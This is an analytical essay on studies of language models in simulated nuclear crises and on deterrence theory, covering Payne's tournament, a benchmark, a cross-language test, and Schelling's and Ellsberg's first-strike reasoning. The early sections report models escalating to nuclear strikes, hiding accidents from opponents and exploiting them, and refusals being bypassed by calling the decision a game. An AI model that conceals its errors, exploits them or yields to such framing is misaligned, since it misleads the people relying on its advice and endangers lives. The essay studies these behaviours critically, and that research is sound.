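The pairing of models mattered as much as the scenario. In a crisis about keeping allies' confidence, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude peaked at a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, but they fit the simple model of escalation, in which the outcome depends on how both sides respond.

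### A strategic war that nobody chose

GPT-5.2 and Gemini played a scenario with a deadline of turn 20, in which each leader was briefed that the other side was trying to overthrow the government. GPT-5.2's last three moves show how an accident could make the outcome differ from what a model intended.

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What it chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | The same | The same |
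| 18 | A nuclear threat against enemy forces | A conventional assault | A conventional assault |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes | The same | Strategic nuclear war |

By turn 19, GPT-5.2 was losing territory and expected Gemini to widen its own nuclear attacks. It described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and ruled out population centres. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and forecast an all-out conventional effort. The accident rule then raised GPT-5.2's action by three steps, the maximum, to an attack on Gemini's capital and cities. The game ended at once, before GPT-5.2 could explain or Gemini could respond.

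If jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely, the chance of such a large accident on that turn was between 1.7% and 5%. In the other accidental case, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and a one-step accident turned the warning into the strike.

The paper explains both accidents, but in some footnotes it states that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper also treats these cases as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to go that far, while crediting Claude with a firm limit. Luck could explain much of the difference between the models. Payne counts ten occasions on which Claude reached level 850, two steps below strategic war. If each carried a 10% risk of an accident, and two-thirds of accidents were large enough to cover those two steps, there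 was about an even chance that at least one of Claude's threats would have become a strategic war.

The accident rule is a crude model of real accidents. It only allowed accidents to escalate the conflict, whereas real weapons can also fail to detonate and real orders can fail to arrive. It is also hard to imagine a malfunction that redirects several battlefield strikes onto a capital city. Still, GPT-5.2 had already decided to fire several nuclear weapons, so the rule made its attack much worse but didn't start it.

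The models' behavior after accidents may be more revealing. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games, and Payne's software prompted the affected model to consider telling its opponent, but none did. Some planned to benefit from the mistake. Gemini, for example, decided to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. But because the higher action gained territory, an accident could help the model that had it, which left little incentive to admit to it. A real government that had hit the wrong target would have a much stronger reason to explain, though it might not be believed.

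### What the 95% figure counts

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether the models are more willing than people to start a nuclear war. A New York Post headline made that claim and called the models "bloodthirsty." Singer quotes the headline, considers it accurate, and writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time.

The paper uses the figure of 95% for two different outcomes. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side reached tactical nuclear use, also in 20 of the 21 games.

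According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, which reads the number off one of the paper's charts, no model took actions at level 450 or above more than 11% of the time. This is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games because an average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear, about 96% of games would include at least one nuclear move.

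Even the count of games with tactical nuclear use may be too high. The category includes every action at 450 or above, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats. A model that threatened to destroy cities without firing anything would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne reports three strategic threats made before either side had crossed the nuclear threshold. An accident could also turn a decision to move tactical weapons forward into a strike.

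### What the rules rewarded

A player who wanted to win Payne's game had good reason to escalate. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, so a concession usually meant losing territory. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but a strike that produced a decisive lead ended the game before the victim could retaliate. This removed the main reason a state has to fear starting a nuclear war, which is the enemy's second-strike capability.

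The same rule helps to explain why nuclear attacks rarely made opponents back down, since backing down from a stronger opponent gave away more territory. The paper's main text reports that opponents backed down after 18% of actions at level 450 or above. An appendix gives 14%, and Payne (2026) gives 25% in *Shall we play a game?*, an article for his university.

Some briefings encouraged escalation even more strongly. In the scenario where Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". Gemini attacked on turn 4 of a possible 15, so the briefing explains the attack better than the deadline does. In another game with the same scenario, Claude noted that the intelligence available to it had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their starting positions, but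 it later escalated and won.

Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting had primed the models. He replied that each model had played both countries, and that the same briefings had produced very different behaviour. That is a good answer to the claim that the briefings dictated every move, but the setting could still have pushed all three models in the same direction, even if they started from different levels of caution.

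Other simulations have had less extreme results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that in AI-assisted games, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage. These results suggest that models don't always escalate until one side is destroyed.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) was a larger study with no opponent or score. It used 151 scenarios written with experts in international relations. About half concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing which real country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000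 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

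The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs about 44% of the time. More worryingly, on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

An officer who asked such a model once would see one answer with a plausible reason, and no sign that the next run might contradict it. Staff could quickly repeat the question and treat disagreement as a warning. But agreement wouldn't prove that the advice was good. Gemini was the most consistent model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

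Recommendations depended heavily on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of their answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states do rely more on early nuclear threats. But if an American analyst used a model to predict North Korean behaviour, the prediction might only reflect a stereotype.

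Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They significantly increased the rate of nuclear options for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. GPT-5.2's choices changed far less in response to these sentences than to the deadlines in Payne's games, where the information it received showed that it was losing.

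The fixed list of answers also leaves out some of what the models would advise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses, often to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would threaten nuclear force less often than the models or be more consistent in their own answers.

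### When the prompt changes language

The language of a prompt can matter as much as the situation it describes. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where only their own country had nuclear weapons. Each model had to choose the last move after nine rounds of play. A nuclear launch would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory without retaliation. According to the prompt, the model's leaders expected it to win. The prompt didn't mention civilians or morality.

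In one version, the model's country was winning comfortably and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of 30 runs in English, but never in Japanese. When the two countries were level, its launch rate was 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. When its country was losing badly, the rates were similar, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese.

Touchent then separately set the language of the prompt and the language the model had to reason in, using the version where the model's country was winning.

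| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language the model reasoned in had the larger effect. The instruction itself also had an effect. When the prompt was in English, adding one sentence telling the model to do its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, as much as changing the military situation from a comfortable lead to a tie.

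Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings has left the models with different associations. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often brought up moral duty and civilian deaths. But the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 explanations from all the models, and the reasons a model writes down aren't always what determined its answer. The translation of the prompts, which Claude did, might also explain the difference. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which didn't translate them, also launched less often in Japanese when its country was winning.

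Switching away from English didn't always make models more cautious. In the same scenario, switching to French or Portuguese raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53% to 100%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language tested. Touchent didn't test Chinese or Russian, the languages that matter most in a crisis between the United States and its main nuclear rivals. Still, two governments using the same model could get different advice because their officers wrote to it in different languages.

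### One model, three results

All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs, reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of its appearances in Payne's tournament, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These rates measure different things, but that alone doesn't explain the wide gap between the first and the last. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time when a launch guaranteed victory with no downside, but hardly ever recommended nuclear use when it was advising a real country and had no score to maximise.

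A single test therefore cannot measure a model's "tendency to escalate", because that tendency is not fixed. A defence ministry would need to test its own system with the instructions, documents and goals its officers would use. An instruction to secure an advantage before the enemy does could have much the same effect as the command to win in Touchent's game.

Calling the exercise a game also changes what models are willing to do. Touchent used a board-game setting because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to what the same models would advise in a real crisis. Refusals also offer weak protection, since a user could get past them by describing the decision as a game.

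The models may also have learned to escalate from human writing. In War on the Rocks in April 2026, Panda and Reddie argued that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public text would learn from the threats but not the doubts.

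Rivera and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing. It is plausible and fits the benchmark, in which models often threaten nuclear force but rarely recommend using it. But it can't explain why the same model behaves so differently from one test to the next, since the model's training was the same each time. Models can also accept defeat. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models, and Claude Opus 4.6, when losing in Touchent's Japanese version, did not launch in 57% of runs.

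Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between models aren't wargames, because wargames are used to study human judgment and these games produce information only about language models. Payne agrees that he is studying "machine psychology", and has written that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT". But he also hopes that, once researchers know where models reason like people, models could play thousands of games to explore how real crises unfold. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, assist human players and analyse the discussion afterwards.

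Their objection is a strong argument against using these results to predict what presidents will do, but a much weaker one against using them to judge decision-support systems, because a government would need to know how a language model behaves before asking it for advice. Even for that purpose, the numbers are out of date. By late 2026, developers had released several newer versions of the models in these studies, and Payne noted that newer versions might behave differently.

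### Turns and minutes

None of these studies tests whether a crisis can move too fast for people to control. In Payne's games, the next turn began only when both models had finished, so answering faster gave a model no advantage. Each turn in Rivera and colleagues' simulation represented a day. In the other two studies, the models gave a single answer and nobody reacted to it.

Under Payne's deadlines, GPT-5.2 escalated because the last turn was its final chance to avoid losing, not because it had less time to think. A president who must launch silo-based missiles before they are destroyed faces both a last chance and little time to think. The tournament therefore provides some evidence about how a last chance affects decisions, but none about the effect of hurried thinking.

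The games also leave no time between moves for suspicions to ease. To test the effect of speed, researchers could run the same crisis with ten seconds, ten minutes and an hour between moves, with new information arriving at a realistic pace. If the fast version escalated and the slow one calmed down, speed would be the likely cause. Wang and Saxena ran a similar test in their simulated stock market, where agents that made decisions more often caused a deeper crash.

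The tournament gives a rough idea of how hard it would be for a person to keep up with the models' reasoning. The three models wrote about 780,000 words of it, or nearly 1,200 words per side per turn. A president with seven minutes to deliberate, reading 250 words a minute, could read about a turn and a half of one side's reasoning. Reading both sides' reasoning for an average game would take about two and a half hours.

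## Does rational-actor deterrence fail under these conditions?

Rational-actor deterrence assumes that leaders won't start a nuclear war if they expect to lose more than they gain. It relies on leaders having citizens to lose, which the language models in these simulations didn't have. According to Arms Control Today, Johnson's book concludes that once AI and autonomy are involved, "rationality-based deterrence logic appears an increasingly untenable proposition". He attributes this to complex information, falsehoods and manipulation.

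A failure of rational-actor deterrence could mean that leaders stop being rational, that rational leaders start wars anyway, or that leaders' decisions no longer control what happens. Each would undermine a different part of the theory.

### What the theory assumes

In its simplest form, rational-actor deterrence theory assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker and knows roughly what the other side can do and is threatening to do. It also assumes that each state has time to compare the likely results of attacking and waiting, and that its forces carry out its orders as intended.

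"Rational" here means choosing the option that seems best given one's aims and beliefs, even if the aims are cruel or the beliefs are wrong. A leader who orders an attack because of a convincing forgery may therefore be acting rationally.

The idea of a single decision-maker was doubtful long before AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found deterrence theory, argued that even a calm, orderly government makes decisions imperfectly. He wrote that a hurried choice can depend on who is present, which studies the staff have finished and how forcefully an adviser speaks. AI might bring some states closer to having a single decision-maker. Horowitz suggests that autocrats, who often distrust their own soldiers, may want algorithms that leave fewer people between themselves and a launch. But the people removed might have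 refused a mistaken order.

Governments have often misjudged each other too. Schaub (2009) writes in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* that Cold War estimates of an enemy's intentions combined its capabilities with worst-case assumptions about what it could achieve. In the 1950s Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but neither existed.

AI makes it easier for governments to misjudge their relative strength because they can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger and both go to war expecting to do well. Johnson (2021) reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections.

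Deterrence can still work when leaders are missing a good deal of information, though. Singer notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against America's 3,700. To be deterred, an American president doesn't need to know how many Chinese warheads would survive an attack, only that some would. The danger is that a leader might wrongly believe AI had made retaliation avoidable.

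Lack of time is harmful mostly because it leaves mistakes like this uncorrected. A leader can compare two outcomes in moments, but checking the facts behind the comparison takes much longer. Singer points out that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came in the first few days, and that leaders later dropped them. With only minutes to decide, they might have acted on one.

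Autonomous weapons threaten the assumption that forces carry out orders as intended. Horowitz gives the example of Poseidon, a Russian underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon. In theory, it could wait near an enemy's coast for years, with no crew to notice a fault or question an order. The US Air Force planned its B-21 bomber with a crew, and the general in charge said he particularly wanted people aboard because of its nuclear role.

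### Bad reasoning, false information and loss of control

Leaders who reason badly might attack even when the available information favours waiting. Johnson draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of why people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Suppose a leader must either accept a certain loss of 50 or take an even chance of losing 110 or nothing. The average loss from the gamble is 55, so a leader who wanted to minimise expected losses would accept the 50, but many people would gamble. A government about to lose a war, or its hold on power, might likewise gamble on using nuclear weapons rather than accept the loss.

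Leaders might also reason well from false information. The theory would then correctly predict their actions, but the result would still be a war that neither side wanted. Johnson himself acknowledges this kind of failure in his 2021 article, which ends by quoting a warning about situations in which rational behaviour may be the most dangerous kind.

Finally, machines might act before the state has decided anything. In "Operation Island Freedom", a drone swarm attacks an aircraft carrier after losing contact with its commanders. Fear of retaliation can't prevent an attack that no leader chose, though that fear can still influence what both governments do next.

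One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether the leaders would have acted differently if they had known the facts. By this test, the Taiwan Strait scenario is mostly a case of false information. In Johnson's account, Chinese leaders approve the attack on Guam because they fear that the United States is about to disarm them. It isn't, and knowing this would have removed their main reason for attacking.

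The other two failures, bad reasoning and loss of control, play smaller parts in the story. The Chinese leaders reason badly by relying too much on a system that nobody has finished testing. They may also have lost some control, because SIAS has already planned and prepared the attack by the time they approve it. If American sensors detected the preparations, Washington could have seen an attack coming before Beijing had chosen one. Johnson doesn't say whether this happened.

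### How sure a leader must be

The rule for crisis stability given earlier compares the losses from striking with the losses from waiting. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) examines this choice.

A leader deciding whether to strike first weighs the loss from doing so, L1, against the loss from being struck first, L2, multiplied by the believed probability of an enemy strike, q. If waiting brings no loss when no attack comes, striking first looks better when q is greater than L1/L2. If L1 is 80 and L2 is 100, the threshold is 0.8, and it falls to 0.4 if better counterforce weapons reduce L1 to 40.

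RAND analysts Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) later applied the same comparison to whole American and Soviet arsenals in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) found that missile defences could stop accidental launches or attacks by smaller countries without upsetting crisis stability, provided the defences weren't too strong. Even if a strong defence couldn't stop a full attack, it could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would lower L1 and make striking first more attractive.

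However, a government that waits usually loses something even if the crisis ends without a nuclear attack. It may lose territory, allies or power at home. If L0 is this loss, the threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0). The table shows the result when the loss from being struck first is 100.

| Loss from waiting, even if no attack comes | Line if striking first costs 80 | Line if striking first costs 40 |
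|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 35 | 69% | 8% |

The political damage from waiting makes little difference when the enemy can retaliate heavily. But if a leader believes a first strike would work well, that damage can lower the threshold for striking to a level that an ordinary crisis might reach.

These figures can illustrate Beijing's decision in the scenario, although the attack there is conventional. Suppose the true chance of an American strike is 5%, SIAS reports 60%, and Chinese leaders think attacking first would cut their losses from 100 to 40. On SIAS's figure, the expected loss from waiting is 60, so they attack. On the true figure, it is only 5, and the same reasoning would have led them to wait.

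More careful leaders would discount a figure from an untested system. If they averaged SIAS's 60% with their own earlier estimate of 5%, they would get 32.5%, which is below the 40% line, so they would wait. But if they also expected to lose 20 by waiting, the line would be 25%, and SIAS's bad estimate would lead even these careful leaders to attack.

The American nuclear strike is harder to explain this way. SPRS had warned of a conventional attack, and a limited nuclear strike would not have disarmed China. A president would have chosen it only because of another false belief, such as confidence that Beijing would back down, or a serious lapse of judgment.

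AI can change the calculation just by changing what leaders believe, for instance by making hidden missiles seem easier to find. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent AI, but reply that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to launch. Both points can be true, because Fearon's argument concerns what a first strike would achieve, while leaders act on what they think it would achieve and on what they think the enemy thinks.

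### When each side fears the other's fear

Schelling began his analysis of this problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two rational players could reason their way into war like this. His answer, set out at length in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was more reassuring than the story suggests. He assumed that each player had a known chance of attacking through madness or by mistake. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5.

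With these values, the players stay at peace as long as each one's chance of attacking for no good reason is below 50%, and war is certain if either chance is higher. If both chances are 20%, each player can see that the other has no reason to strike first, so their fears don't build on each other. If one player's chance rises to 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first expects this and attacks too.

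Fear builds gradually on both sides only if one side's danger increases the other's through something other than a clear decision. Nervousness can do this, since a frightened burglar is more likely to shoot by accident, which gives the householder more reason to be frightened. Schelling found that a warning system, which he called "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness", could have the same effect even if everyone stayed calm. A government that fears attack will want its system to respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. This puts the enemy in greater danger, so the enemy adjusts its own system.

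Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side starts with a 5% chance of attacking by mistake and adds 0.5 percentage points for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both chances settle at 10%. If each side adds 0.9 points instead, they settle at 50%. If each adds a full point or more, they never settle. In Schelling's version, too, the process settles only if the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1. This is the same condition under which an exchange of moves died out in the simple model of escalation.

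In the 0.9 example, the danger passes 40% after fifteen rounds of adjustment. A leader who believed that striking first would cut losses from 100 to 40 would then have reason to attack deliberately, even though the danger began as a risk of error. Fifteen rounds would take about two weeks if officers reviewed their warning criteria once a day, giving diplomats time to act, but only two and a half minutes if software adjusted the criteria every ten seconds.

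Each adjustment makes sense for the side that makes it, but both sides end up worse off. Schelling found that two equally dangerous players who had to have identical warning systems would do best with none. He also saw that they would struggle to agree on less sensitive systems, because neither could check how long the other's officers would wait to be sure. An alarm threshold inside secret software would be at least as hard to check.

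The reassuring half of Schelling's analysis depends on both players knowing exactly how likely the other is to attack by mistake. Two governments with untested AI wouldn't know each other's likelihood of doing so, and might not know their own. This uncertainty is a better argument for Johnson's conclusion than the claim that leaders will become irrational, because it applies even to careful people if their machines are secret and unfamiliar.

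### The older dispute over rational leaders

Decades before military AI became a concern, critics of the theory were arguing about how leaders think. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe. They tend to see an enemy's actions as more centralised and better planned than they are. They also underestimate how threatening their own precautions look, so the enemy's response to them seems unprovoked.

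Jervis also doubted how much safety nuclear stalemate provides in practice. Johnson quotes his judgment that its stabilising effect, "although not trivial, is not so powerful". Jervis compared the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes wouldn't make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other just as much. Johnson similarly expects governments to use any safety gained from AI in nuclear command to take more risks, which would be a rational choice.

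In the 1980s Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used studies of past crises to argue against rational deterrence theory. They found that leaders who challenged a stronger opponent often did so because they felt weak, not because they saw an opportunity. Trouble at home or a worsening military position led them to convince themselves that the opponent wouldn't respond. Argentina's military rulers, for example, faced unrest when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and they persuaded themselves that Britain would not fight. A stronger threat may not deter leaders who are already explaining threats away.

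According to Johnson, Alexander George and Richard Smoke found that deterrence often fails because the attacker believes it can control the risks. A decision-support system that attaches a precise probability to each option could encourage that belief.

Defenders of rational deterrence theory, notably Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, replied that case studies of crises mostly examine deterrence after it has already failed or come under strain. If a threat works so well that nobody challenges it, historians have no crisis to study. They also argued that the theory can succeed without leaders doing the calculations in their heads, as long as they behave as though they did.

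The first reply is a fair criticism of anyone who uses crises to estimate how often deterrence fails. But even a low failure rate matters when one failure could kill millions. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years would be about 40%. The second reply is stronger for choices that leaders make repeatedly and can learn from, but no leader has had practice at deciding whether to follow a machine's advice to launch a nuclear attack.

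AI might also correct some of the weaknesses that the critics found. Rendall and colleagues accept that decisions could become more rational if AI made them. But they cite Payne's warning that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Those officials could imagine how frightened and cornered the other side felt. A machine that lacked this understanding could reason correctly from wrong assumptions about its opponent.

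The two camps disagree less about false information than about the other issues. A defender of rational deterrence can accept everything that happens in Beijing in the Taiwan Strait scenario and say the theory predicted it. Lebow and Stein's evidence is more relevant to the final step in Washington, where a president would have had to believe that China would absorb a nuclear strike and stop.

### Secure forces and trust in machines

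Horowitz applies the theory to states' decisions to adopt AI. He argues that states take more risks with AI when they doubt they could retaliate. A state that fears losing its forces or leaders in a first strike has more to gain from speed, so it may accept an unreliable warning algorithm. A state confident that it could retaliate gains little from such an algorithm because it can wait for better evidence.

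This would explain why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI at the core of nuclear operations, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may also be more tempted by automation. He argues that many predictions of reckless automation assume governments will act against their own interests, since militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation.

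New technologies can go through periods of hype and distrust, which matter here too. During the American Civil War, for example, Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that were ready for use, and preferred familiar muzzle-loaders. With enough experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

Too much or too little trust in a warning system can put a false estimate into the first-strike calculation. Officers who trust the system too much may believe a false alarm, and those who trust it too little may ignore a correct report that an alarm is false. Horowitz thinks slight distrust could still be useful in missile warning as a safeguard against automation bias. He thinks the danger is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system whose safety problems remain unsolved. The two governments in the Taiwan Strait scenario are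 at this point when they rush SPRS and SIAS into service.

Matching trust in automated systems to their performance will be unusually hard in nuclear crises. Drivers learn when to doubt a navigation app because it often sends them the wrong way and they find out quickly, but warning officers have no real attacks to learn from. One government could also trust its machines completely while its rival assumes that nobody would.

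Horowitz's argument is more reassuring about a single state than about two rivals. In Schelling's game, both players attack if either one's chance of attacking is above the limit. The United States may be confident enough to keep risky AI out of its own nuclear forces, but its safety also depends on what a less confident rival does. American superiority in finding and destroying missiles may even cause both American confidence and the rival's fear.

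His argument also applies less well to conventional AI. SPRS and SIAS first cause trouble by recommending a bomber flight and a conventional attack, and a state with a perfectly secure nuclear force might still want fast software for such decisions. Horowitz accepts that conventional AI could threaten stability even if governments took every precaution with their nuclear systems. The link between secure forces and caution is a plausible prediction, but there is no evidence to test it.

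### A war that people would still start

Singer makes the strongest case for rational leaders, arguing that AI won't start a nuclear war because no politician would give up the decision. He points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch, and the chairman has no wish to share that authority. If Singer is right, leaders are unlikely to lose control of the nuclear launch itself, but drones and other conventional weapons could still act before anyone had decided to use them.

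Singer's article is much less reassuring about false information. He thinks AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, because it feeds an arms race, adds to misjudgments and supports weapons that leave less time to decide. He compares the present with the years before the First World War, when leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage. That belief helped drive the rush to war in 1914, but the new technology turned out to favour defence. In terms of the first-strike calculation, they had badly underestimated L1. Singer sees a similar belief today, that AI rewards whoever strikes first in conventional war.

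A reader's comment on Singer's article raises a harder case. Leaders might refuse to let a machine start a war but still automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter. An automatic response to a false report of attack would combine false information with loss of control. The leaders would have chosen rationally, but years earlier and without knowing the circumstances in which the machine would carry out their choice.

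### The version of the critique that survives

Johnson's claim is too strong if it means that fear of retaliation will stop restraining leaders, because his scenario doesn't require that. The Chinese leaders attack because they fear an American strike, and a leader indifferent to nuclear attack would have had less reason to listen to SIAS. People reason badly under pressure, as Jervis, Lebow and Stein argued, but they did so before AI, and there is little evidence yet that AI makes leaders' reasoning worse in a nuclear crisis.

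There is much better support for a narrower claim, that rational leaders can choose war because their beliefs are false. Deterrence theory explains how leaders will choose given what they believe, but it can't ensure that those beliefs are true. AI could give them a false estimate of the enemy's intentions, or of what a first strike would achieve, too quickly for anyone to check it. If each side's software also responds to the other's precautions, steps that are sensible individually can make both governments more dangerous. Leaders' rationality would then do little to prevent war and may lead them into it.

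The theory remains useful because it shows which forces make false information less dangerous. If a leader rates the harm from striking first at 95 and from being struck first at 100, the leader would wait even if the software falsely reported a 90% chance of attack. This reasoning protects against an all-out first strike. A leader is less deterred from ordering a conventional attack on Guam or a single nuclear strike meant as a warning, because the leader may expect the enemy's reply to be limited too.

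## Automated nuclear threats as a bargaining tool

Even a leader who calculates carefully might hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine, so that an enemy will believe a threat that no sane person would carry out. A leader who keeps control can still change their mind, which can be a weakness in bargaining because the enemy can count on them to back down.

### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

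Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens to attack Britain with nuclear weapons if British forces intervene. Carrying out the threat would expose Russia to nuclear retaliation far worse than losing Estonia. British leaders can work this out, so they may ignore the threat.

Threats to defend one's own territory are usually credible. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would defend France. Some political scientists, whom Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call "nuclear coercion skeptics" in *Delegating Destruction*, conclude that nuclear weapons are of little use except for self-defence.

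However, a threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. If the harm to Britain were 5 from backing down and 100 from a nuclear attack, a calculating government would back down once it put the chance of attack above 5%.

### Binding oneself and leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed two ways to make such threats believable. One is to give up the ability to back down. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he borrowed the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to prevent an accident. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other realises it, the other has to give way to avoid a crash.

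In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to create this impression with words alone. He told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling thought it could be rational to make a response truly automatic, provided the enemy understood the consequences and had control of its own forces. But he expected an enemy to assume that the government would reconsider at the last moment. Software could remove that chance to reconsider, because a program launches when its conditions are met, regardless of the consequences.

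Schelling's other solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, the driver can press the accelerator to the floor and refuse to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't want to crash, but the threat is believable because a crash could happen anyway. A government could create a similar risk by relying on error-prone warning software or by giving officers less time to check its alarms.

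Schelling also worked out how large the risk should be. Suppose the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and nothing happens, but loses X if the threatener attacks. It will obey if the chance of attack after defiance, π, is greater than 1/(1 + X). The threat may also go off by accident before the target can obey, and Schelling assumed that the chance of this is απ, a fraction of π. If the threatener gains 1 from obedience and loses Y in an accident, the threat is worth making only if π is less than 1/(α(1 + Y)).

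Suppose a nuclear war would do each side 999 times as much harm as losing what is at stake, and that α is 1%. A fully automatic threat, with π at 100%, then has a 1% chance of going off by accident, so its expected harm is about ten times what it could gain. A threat with π at only 0.2% is still enough to make the target obey, and it has a one in 50,000 chance of going off by accident. By this reasoning, a machine that is certain to launch is a far worse bargaining tool than a small risk that nobody fully controls. But the small risk works only if the target notices it and estimates it correctly.

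### What Perimeter did

The Soviet system Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was designed for retaliation after the leadership had been killed. It is the closest any state is known to have come to automating a nuclear launch. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how it worked, relying largely on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build it.

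A senior official had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected any, it checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it could, and there were no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down. If it could not communicate, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. If they decided to launch, command missiles would take off and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

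The Soviets tested this last stage on 13 November 1984, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the newspaper article that made the system public. A command missile relayed a launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

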